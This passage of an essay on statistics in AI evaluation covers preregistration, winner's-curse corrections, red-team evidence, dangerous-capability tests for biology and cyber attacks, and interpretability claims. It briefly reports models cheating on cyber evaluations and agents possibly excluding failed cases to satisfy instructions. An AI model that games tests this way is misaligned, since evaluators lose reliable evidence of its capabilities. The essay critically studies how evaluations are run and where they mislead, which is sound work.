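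But a second trial without a significant benefit doesn't necessarily refute the claim. With surgery for bleeding near the surface of the brain, the odds of a poor outcome were 31% lower in the first trial's subgroup and 14% lower in the second trial. The second trial had only 601 patients, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 20% increase. That range includes the original estimate, so the surgery might still work as well as it first appeared to.

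### Registering a test on the next model

AI evaluation has little comparable history, but some researchers have started to build it. Under the protocol in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, from June 2026, a researcher uses existing models to settle the prompts, settings and analysis. The researcher registers these, along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. This prevents the researcher from tuning the prompts to the test model, because it hasn't been released when the prompts are registered.

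Its designers tried the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and in practice none were. In the other, it read food diaries from 100 people for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The designers ran 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the randomness of the answers and whether the model saw one item or ten at once. They counted a configuration as a successful p-hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

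On the reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a false result, and 17 of these (74%) failed on the next model. On the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) failed. The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. One of seven configurations that had worked on the previous model also worked on Grok 4.20.

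These percentages partly reflect the low threshold for a p-hack. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so a model that guessed at random would fail to repeat a false diary result about 69% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations on the diary task reached 53%, compared with 27% of those whose configuration had already reached it on the previous model. Success on one model therefore barely predicted success on the next, which suggests that many of the diary p-hacks were luck. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the threshold for an ordinary 5% test on 100 answers, and neither reached it again on the next model.

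The review task gives more evidence of a real weakness carrying over from one model to the next. About 12% of all combinations gave a false result on this task, compared with 26% of configurations that had given one with the previous model. The higher figure rests on only six cases, but it suggests that the protocol can't remove a bias that successive models share.

Registering the study matters as much as waiting for the new model. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for a newer model without registering, then tried every configuration, would often have found one that gave a false result. For a study registered on a random day during the period studied, the median wait for the next model would have been about ten days.

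A more serious objection is that a new model is a new population, but this matters little in the two tasks above, where the model is used as a measuring instrument. Whether a person ate less on the second day doesn't depend on which model reads the diary. The researchers also resampled the diaries to create real differences of known size, and the next model detected them about as reliably as a second run of the same model did.

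In the running example, however, the claim is about the model itself. A code search tool might help an older model find code that a newer one can find unaided, so if the registered test fails on the newer model, the tool may still help the older one. PRAISE-2 also enrolled new people, but it chose them by the same kind of diagnosis, whereas two successive AI models can differ in ways that nobody has listed.

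The evaluator could deal with this by running both models on new tasks from family A. If the older model passes and the newer one fails, the claim may hold only for the older model, but the evaluator would need to compare the two gains directly to be sure they differ. If both fail in a large enough test, luck is the best explanation for the original 17.5 points. Retesting is easier here than in medicine, because an evaluator can give the same model another thousand tasks, provided its developer still offers that version.

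The evaluator should also register, before the test, what a failure on the newer model will mean. Otherwise the evaluator can defend any claim by saying that the new model is different, which adds another condition to the claim after a failed test.

### Correcting the winner's score

Some evaluators care more about how well their chosen system will perform than about whether a claim is true. If they try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score, luck will tend to inflate that score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Luck inflates the gain in the best of five families in the same way.

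Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, published a correction in May 2026 called SIREN. It begins when the search for better prompts has ended:

1. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a set of questions that played no part in the search.
2. They split these questions at random into two halves and score every prompt on the first half. Prompts with higher scores get more weight.
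3. They score the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. They repeat this with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

Within each split, the method uses separate questions to choose a prompt and to grade it. It then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, which captures their effect on both the choice and the grade. This doesn't require repeating the search, which usually takes the most computation.

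Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions with 11 models, two search methods and four budgets. Reporting the winner's score gave results that were 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference. In 67 of 176 comparisons, using the winner's score also gave the wrong answer about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while SIREN gave the wrong answer in nine.

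That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference uses SIREN's own way of weighting prompts. In these experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Most people would use the winning prompt, which may really be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap includes any such real difference as well as error, so the true winner's curse in their experiments could be smaller than 1 to 3 points.

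An evaluator could adapt the method by using half of some new attempts to pick the family that looks best, then measuring the gain in that family on the other half. This would estimate the gain from routinely picking the best-looking family. It wouldn't show whether the tool helps in family A, because different splits might lead to different choices. To find that out, the evaluator needs an ordinary retest in A and has to decide how large to make it.

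### The price of a second test

A repeat of the original test in family A, with 80 new attempts with the tool and 80 without, has about a 60% chance of passing if the true gain is 17.5 points, as first observed. If the true gain is nearer 7 points, the estimate from partial pooling, the chance is only about 14%.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of passing needs a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 to allow for bad luck. For a gain of 7 points, the standard error must be 2.5 points. Solving √(0.5/n) = 0.025 gives n = 800.

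| New attempts with the tool, and the same number without | Chance of passing if the true gain is 17.5 points | Chance of passing if the true gain is 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60% | 14% |
| 130 | 81% | 20% |
| 400 | more than 99% | 51% |
| 800 | more than 99% | 80% |

The last row needs 1,600 attempts in family A alone, twice as many as the whole original evaluation. An evaluator who trusts the first result will plan for about 130 attempts on each side, and if the true gain is 7 points, that retest will fail four times out of five. INSPIRE had a similar weakness. King and colleagues designed it to have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit if the drug halved deaths, which was reasonable only if the earlier subgroup result was roughly right. The final confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large, but not a 20% reduction in the death rate.

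An evaluator also learns little from a small retest that fails. Suppose they start out thinking the tool is equally likely to be useless or to add 7 points in family A. A failed retest with 80 attempts on each side lowers the probability that the tool helps only from 50% to 47%, because the retest would probably have failed either way. A failed retest with 800 attempts on each side lowers it to 17%. After the small retest, the evaluator could still reasonably believe the tool helps and look for an even narrower version of the claim.

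## Dangerous-capability evaluations

The evaluator in the example hopes to show that a tool helps. Evaluators who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into networks or helping people make biological weapons, often hope to find that the model lacks them, because a developer would like to conclude that its model is safe to release. "The model can be made to do X" is an existence claim, and "the model cannot do X" is an absence claim. Trying again after a failure is the normal way to test an existence claim, but narrowing an absence claim until it passes can make a dangerous model look safe.

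### One success and many failures

A single verified success is enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a test network after 39 failed attempts with other prompts and tools, it can break into that network. The failures are evidence of how reliable the model is, but they don't cast doubt on the success. Evaluators call this search for prompts, tools or extra training that bring out a capability "elicitation", and a real attacker would search in the same way.

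The evaluator has to check that the success is real. If an automated grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do the task has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Models can also reach a goal by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The best of 40 prompts can prove that a model is capable, but that prompt's success rate will look too high until the evaluator measures it again on new attempts.

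No number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks a capability, because the next prompt might work. A larger computing budget might work too, since the AI Security Institute found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. Evaluators therefore have good reason to make narrower claims. "The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" might become "it cannot help novices" after the model helps an expert, and then "it cannot take a novice through the whole process unaided" after it helps a novice with one step. Each version is easier to pass because fewer kinds of success would contradict it, but readers of the conclusion may remember only that the model passed its biological weapons test.

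Absence claims also differ from the tool example, where an evaluator who drops family E discards a result that could easily be chance. An absence claim fails when the model succeeds at something dangerous, and that success proves the matching existence claim. An evaluator who narrows the claim from "cannot help anyone" to "cannot help novices" has learned that the model can help experts. This may be the most important finding of the evaluation, and it stays true whether or not the narrower claim holds.

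### How much a clean round proves

If a model does something harmful in 1% of trials, the chance that 100 independent trials produce no harmful result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Suppose that after each round with a harmful result, the evaluator narrows the domain, for instance from all chemistry questions to the ones a novice might ask, and runs 100 new trials in the narrower domain. If the true rate is still 1% in each new domain, the chance that at least one of five rounds produces no harmful result is 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%.

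If the model had to pass all five rounds, its chance of success would be only 0.7%. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities by splitting that claim into more and more specific parts. Splitting the claim makes it harder to pass if the conclusion depends on every part, but in the narrowing loop the evaluator needs only one part to pass.

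After n clean trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This bound, known as the "rule of three", is the rate p that would produce n clean trials only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so 100 clean trials put the upper bound at about 3%.

That bound assumes one round in a domain chosen beforehand. At a true rate of 3%, one round of 100 is clean about 5% of the time, but at least one of five rounds is clean 22% of the time. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the evaluator can allow each round a 1% risk, which raises the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n. Five tries weaken the conclusion modestly, from "below 3%" to "below 4.6%", but even the corrected bound covers only the domain that was clean.

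Rare harms are a bigger problem. The table shows how often a round of testing finds no harm at different true rates of harm. The middle column is for a round of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True rate of harmful results | 100 trials | 520 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 59% | less than 0.1% |
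| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| Upper bound after a clean round | 3% | 0.57% | 0.03% |

### What a red team can prove

A red team attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far the results should change someone's mind about the model. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the model causes harm at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 520 prompts without harm cut the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. If it is 1 in 1,000, the same result cuts the odds by only 23%, so someone who began 50% confident in the higher rate should still be about 43% confident in it.

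Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether and notes that, for common harms, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two hypothesised rates exceeds about 1 in 750. If that rate is 1 in 100, the worse hypothesis predicts about five harmful outputs and the better one about 2.6, so even a run with one harmful output favours the better hypothesis, though less strongly than a clean run does.

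These comparisons are about how often a model causes harm. If the question is whether it can produce a certain output at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced example is far stronger evidence than any number of trials without that output.

It's also easy to count too many trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's framework. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a new random seed. Prompts written from a common template aren't independent either. If every template has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, then 100 prompts provide roughly as much information as 29 independent ones.

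A single skilled attempt can still be very informative. Suppose such an attempt would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. But if it would have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts those odds by only a third. Evaluators can estimate the 90% figure by attacking a model they know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

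Without these details, readers can't tell what a clean result means. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. Even with exact figures, a clean result on one kind of prompt sets no upper limit on harm from other kinds.

### An auditor who can look anywhere

Testers usually follow their hunches, moving to a new type of question when the model seems safe on the current one. This makes ordinary p-values unreliable. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with e-processes, running measures of evidence that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

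The audit tests two competing null hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the model meets a minimum standard in every subgroup of cases above a certain size. Rejecting it means the model falls short in at least one of these subgroups. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will, within a set budget, settle on subgroups where the model falls short. Rejecting it means the model has passed the audit.

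Suppose the standard is 90% correct, and the auditor starts with $1 and bets that the model gets only 60% right. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. The model gets two cases from one subgroup right, which leaves the auditor with 44 cents. The auditor moves to another subgroup, where the model gets three cases wrong, and the money grows to $28.44. At a 5% error rate, the auditor needs $20 to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the standard, so the model has failed after five cases.

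The auditor can carry money from one subgroup to the next because the model's null covers them all. On average, a bet breaks even if the model is right exactly 90% of the time in a subgroup, and loses money if the model does better. So if the null is true, the auditor can't expect to profit in any subgroup, whatever order they are visited in. In the narrowing loop, by contrast, moving from family A to family B means testing a different claim. The drawback of carrying money across subgroups is that a win shows only that the model falls short in some subgroup, not which one.

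The auditor's null can't be usefully tested until the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a weakness on the next case. Zhou and colleagues proved that any valid test before then would pass a good model no more often than its error rate lets it pass a bad one. Once the auditor has used the budget, they start a new bet in the opposite direction, that the model beats the standard on the cases they choose. The two tests don't need a Bonferroni correction, since the two nulls can't both be true. If the model meets the standard everywhere, there is no weak subgroup for the auditor to settle on.

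Passing an audit shows only that the auditor found no weakness. Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that did badly on some chemistry questions and compared several auditors. Those that followed a fixed plan often missed the weakness, so the model passed. That verdict was correct in the narrow sense that those auditors hadn't found a weak subgroup, but anyone who concluded that the model had no weaknesses would have been wrong. A pass supports the broader conclusion only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that existed.

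Another audit covered a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where agreement was low, even though it had no access to the category labels.

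In these experiments, a subgroup had to make up at least 5% of cases to count. That threshold is sensible for clinical notes, but the model's null hypothesis would not cover a jailbreak that works on one request in 10,000.

### OpenAI's biology study

An early study of AI and biological weapons shows how a correction for multiple tests can favour the developer. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Each participant wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

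With GPT-4, accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups, a total of 50 comparisons, and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 at the usual 5% level, each p-value had to be below 0.001. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

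Walsh (2024) described the dispute as being about whether OpenAI should have used a correction that changed which results counted as significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the correction is for people who search through many unrelated comparisons for a significant result. In his view, this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate, and a single test would have answered it. He called for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test.

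Marcus makes a good case that total accuracy was the natural outcome to test. But OpenAI also measured completeness, innovation, time and difficulty, and its report doesn't name a main outcome fixed in advance. Some of his other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 were more likely to score at least 8 out of 10, and he compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. He also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 17% of the time.

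OpenAI called its result inconclusive and said that GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. It also acknowledged that missing a danger could be much worse than a false alarm, whereas standard corrections are meant to prevent false alarms.

### Correcting in the right direction

Suppose success in the running example meant completing a step towards a weapon. Family A's p-value of 0.013 is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, so the evaluator could report "no significant gain in any family". Yet the data are compatible with a gain of up to 33 points in family A (17.5 plus 1.96 standard errors). A stricter threshold makes it harder to claim that the tool helps, so the evaluator is more likely to issue this reassuring report.

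An evaluator who wants to show that a model is safe should start by assuming that it is dangerous. They could set the largest acceptable gain at 10 points and test whether the data rule out a gain that large. The data rule it out for the average over five families, because the average gain of 2 points is 2.26 standard errors below the limit. When each family is tested separately, the data rule it out only for family E, whose gain is 2.06 standard errors below the limit. Family D just misses at 1.90, and family A's gain is above the limit.

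The narrowing loop runs in reverse when an evaluator starts with "the gain is below 10 points in every family" and drops the most worrying family each time the claim fails. The evaluator ends with "the gain is below 10 points in family E", which passes. Correcting for this search would make the evaluator more cautious, because dividing the error allowance by five raises the threshold to 2.58, and E then fails too. No correction is needed if the evaluator has to show that every family is safe, because a model with a dangerous family could pass only if that family passed its own test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. An evaluator should therefore correct for a search when any one of its results would be enough to reach the verdict they want.

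The threshold also depends on how bad each of the two errors is. In these evaluations, missing a gain means missing a danger, and the Bonferroni correction makes this more likely. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory, under which a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are low enough given the harm of being wrong. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds must be no higher than 1 to 100.

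Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking the tool is equally likely to add 17.5 points in family A or nothing. After 80 attempts with the tool and 80 without, this rule would clear the tool only if the measured success rate was at least 7.7 points *lower* with it. A useless tool would cause a false alarm 83% of the time, because so few attempts rarely give enough evidence to clear it. After 800 of each, the rule would clear the tool if the measured gain was below about 7 points, and a useless tool would cause a false alarm only 0.2% of the time.

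Without the correction, fifty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The evaluator could use a loose threshold to decide what to study further, then run a larger test on new data before reaching a verdict. Marcus's proposal for a follow-up with one registered test fits this approach.

### A laboratory trial with novices

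OpenAI's study tested whether people could find and write down information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices carry out laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

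Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Four of the 77 people with language models did this, compared with five of the 76 without. The main claim, that the models would raise the completion rate, therefore failed, though the narrower results were more mixed.

| Outcome | Status | With language models | Internet only | Result |
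|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Registered main outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | Planned secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Planned supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | p = 0.025 |
| A typical task, from a model pooling all five | Chosen after the results | – | – | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

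Hong and colleagues didn't correct for the four secondary outcomes because each task measures a different skill. This is defensible for a claim about one skill, as Rubin would argue, but the cell culture result stood out only after they had looked at all four. Correcting for this by multiplying its p-value of 0.025 by four gives 0.10. The result also excludes people who missed too many sessions, and access to a language model might have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues still write in their discussion that language models "did improve cell culture performance", which is a stronger claim than the result for all participants supports.

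Other analyses also leaned towards a benefit. Participants with language models successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, a larger share of these participants completed the step. Tests for differences between subgroups, such as people with more biology experience, found none.

They also changed the plan by replacing the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers and, after the trial, lowering the amount of virus that counted as success. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used language models, so they couldn't choose changes that gave the result they preferred.

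The main result is weak evidence of safety. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, nearly three times the share that did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of language models runs from a 76% lower success rate to one 2.6 times as high. A developer who reported only that the trial found no significant benefit would omit most of what a regulator needs to know.

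Someone worried about biological weapons therefore has reason to take the exploratory results seriously, even though those results wouldn't confirm a benefit in an ordinary scientific paper. The pooled estimate also suggests that the models probably didn't raise success on a typical task by more than 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because newer models may help more and users may get better at working with them.

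A developer also can't generalize the result to "language models don't help novices with biology". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The tasks were all on a computer, with no laboratory work. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a study of novices can underestimate what a more skilled user could get from the same model.

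### When a model passes the test

Claims that AI models lack a dangerous capability can go out of date as models improve. OpenAI's biology study tested GPT-4, so its results did not show what later models could do. In June 2025, about a year and a half after the study, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the highest risk tier for biological weapons.

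Cybersecurity tests have gone out of date even faster. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and then built harder ranges. Evaluators need harder tests to measure stronger models, but each new test also lets them say again that no model has beaten their hardest test, even though no model has become safer.

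That claim soon failed for Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger security than the earlier one, and the designers hadn't planted a way in.

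Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. One success would have been enough to show that the model can complete the test. Twelve out of 12 also show that it is reliable under these conditions, with a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Leaving out the stopped run slightly affects GPT-6 Astra's success rate but not the conclusion that it can complete the test.

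The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show what the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A developer could respond with the narrower claim that its model can't break into a network whose defenders are watching. That might be true, but the institute didn't test it.

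Tests with several levels of difficulty make it easier to see where a claim that a model lacks a capability still holds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware at four levels. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the claim now applies only to the Elite level. The labels are an imperfect guide to what a model will find difficult, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

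Developers' safety frameworks also contain conditions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Each condition excludes some dangerous abilities. For example, a model that needed occasional human help, or could attack only a few such critical systems, would not meet the first definition.

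If a developer had to prove that a model met every condition before acting, it could keep finding reasons why the latest success didn't quite count. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, and on that basis it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof.

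## Interpretability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do, while interpretability researchers look inside the network to find out how it does it. Many of their claims are about a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. They can usually generate thousands of prompts, so a lucky sample is less of a concern than it would be for an evaluator with 80 attempts on each side. But they also choose the task, the prompts, the method for finding the circuit and the way of scoring it, and they can change any of these after a claim fails.

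### How a claim about a mechanism shrinks

Suppose a researcher wants to explain how a language model keeps track of people in a story. That is too broad to test, so they pick a popular task called indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researcher finds a circuit that works on these sentences but fails when the names come in a different order, so they limit the claim to one sentence template. If the circuit still scores badly on one metric, they can report another. By then the claim covers only one metric on one kind of sentence, rather than how the model follows stories.

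Each of these steps addresses a real problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the best-known circuit for this task failed on ordinary inputs, and other work in which different templates led to different circuits in the same model. A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, called edges. Some researchers score a circuit while keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges that aren't part of the circuit. In the paper's own experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's edges.

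A claim can also depend on one dataset without anyone noticing. Researchers often guess what a neuron responds to by reading the sentences that activate it most strongly. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT, a Google language model, using several collections of text. They found that the same neuron could seem to represent one simple idea in one collection and a different idea in another, which they called an "interpretability illusion." Each collection covers only a small part of English, so its top sentences may share a theme that reveals little about what the neuron responds to in general. Testing more sentences from the same collection would have kept confirming the wrong meaning.

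### Refining a hypothesis in the open

*Causal scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general test for claims about mechanisms. A hypothesis specifies what information each part of a network uses, so changing any other information should not harm performance. For example, if the hypothesis is that a component checks only whether a string starts with "(", researchers can replace its output for one such string with its output for another. They make as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, choosing them at random, and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

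The researchers tried it on a small network that had learned to recognise balanced strings of parentheses. A string is balanced if it has as many "(" as ")" and if, reading from the right, the "(" never outnumber the ")". The network has several attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the string. Their first hypothesis was that two heads compare the counts and a third checks the order.

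The initial hypothesis recovered 88% of the network's performance. But a plot showed that one of the counting heads also reacted to strings starting with ")", even when the counts were equal. Adding this to the hypothesis raised the score to 93%. The researchers then made more detailed claims about where the heads get their information, and the scores fell.

| Hypothesis | Loss (lower is better) | Performance recovered |
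|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the order | 0.52 | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, plus where those two heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% |
| As in the second row, plus how the third head checks the order | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a better account of an early component | 0.68 | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of all three heads together | 1.22 | 72% |

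This record is more useful than a single claim that passed, because readers can see every version and what each change achieved. The researchers kept making the hypothesis more specific even after reaching the best score, which gave it more ways to fail. The improvement from 88% to 93% is unlikely to be luck, even though all the tests used the same pool of strings. The loss fell by 0.22, more than four standard errors, which would still be significant after correcting for a dozen tries.

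The scores are harder to interpret. The scale sets 0% at the loss from shuffling the network's answers, 4.30, which is a very low standard. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always giving a 26% chance of "balanced" would produce a loss of about 0.57. With that as 0%, the best hypothesis recovers 48% instead of 93%, and the combined one does worse than this constant guess. The researchers later said they should have included this comparison. They still thought the result was meaningful, because scrubbing leaves a network very confident even when it's wrong. The combined version did classify 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

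One of the researchers later called this their biggest regret about the project and wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." No pass mark had been set beforehand, so nobody could say whether 72% was a refusal.

A pass mark alone wouldn't have been enough, though, because a hypothesis can score higher by claiming less. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the performance but explains nothing. Chan and colleagues also studied how a small language model repeats a sequence it has seen before. Their first hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance, and the score rose to 86% when they allowed information to flow along extra routes. Those routes may well be real, but adding each one also removed a way for the hypothesis to fail.

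AI agents can now narrow failed hypotheses and test them again. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) includes a prompt that lists an agent's refuted hypotheses, with instructions to explain why they failed and constrain the next proposal accordingly. An agent could satisfy the last instruction by exception-barring, which means simply excluding the cases where a hypothesis failed.

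### Thousands of defensible analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much a claim about a circuit depends on the analyst's choices. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and circuits might supply some of the evidence for this. But that evidence isn't very useful if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same model, would report something different.

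The study used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Mahale registered 18,480 combinations of settings, taking every setting from a published implementation. The combinations differed in the method for finding the circuit, the way of disabling components, the metric, the prompts and several other choices. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. For 8,279 of these, the rule for choosing a circuit's size produced no circuit. The other 7,561 each led to a claim.

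A fixed program, published with the study, turned each circuit into a short statement of where it mainly lies in the network (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it uses (few, some or many). Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Mahale had registered 20% as the level above which the evidence would count as unstable. The most common statement, "early layers, many components", came from 41% of the combinations, and the next, "late layers, few components", from 28%.

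This leaves plenty of room for forking paths. Of the combinations that gave a claim, 44% placed the behaviour in the late layers and 48% in the early layers, so an analyst who hoped for either answer could get it using existing methods and published settings.

Mahale then checked whether a few choices explained the disagreement, and compared the results with randomly chosen circuits.

| What stays the same | Pairs with different claims | Random circuits |
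|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The metric | 59.4% | – |
| Nothing, but the claim mentions only the layers | 57.3% | – |
| Circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Circuit size, and the claim mentions only the layers | 27.1% | 38.2% |

When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones agreed more often than the random ones overall, so they evidently carry some information about the network. The top row misleadingly makes them look less consistent than random circuits. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the network, so all circuits of this kind lead to the same statement.

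Circuit size explains much of the headline figure too. Mahale's counts imply that all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the statement "early layers, many components", and these make up 87% of the combinations that led to it. Another 2,492 circuits had only 10 edges. Mahale says the two most common statements contradict each other, but the analysts might be answering different questions, because a 10-edge circuit in the late layers could be the most important part of a 10,000-edge circuit spread through the whole network.

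The 27% figure, by contrast, understates the instability of smaller circuits because it averages in the very large ones, which never produced different statements from others of the same size. For circuits of up to 2,000 edges, two of equal size produced different statements between 34% and 58% of the time. A person would have the best chance of understanding these smaller circuits, so their instability remains a serious problem.

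Mahale had drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. One registered result was still misleading. Mahale had predicted that analysts' statements would differ more often than the circuits' behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points, and the gap was 33 points. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of 10 points at six of the ten sizes. The paper reports the registered pass and warns readers against relying on it alone. The unregistered check made the conclusion more accurate, and registration ensured that readers also saw the original result.

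### Different circuits for one computation

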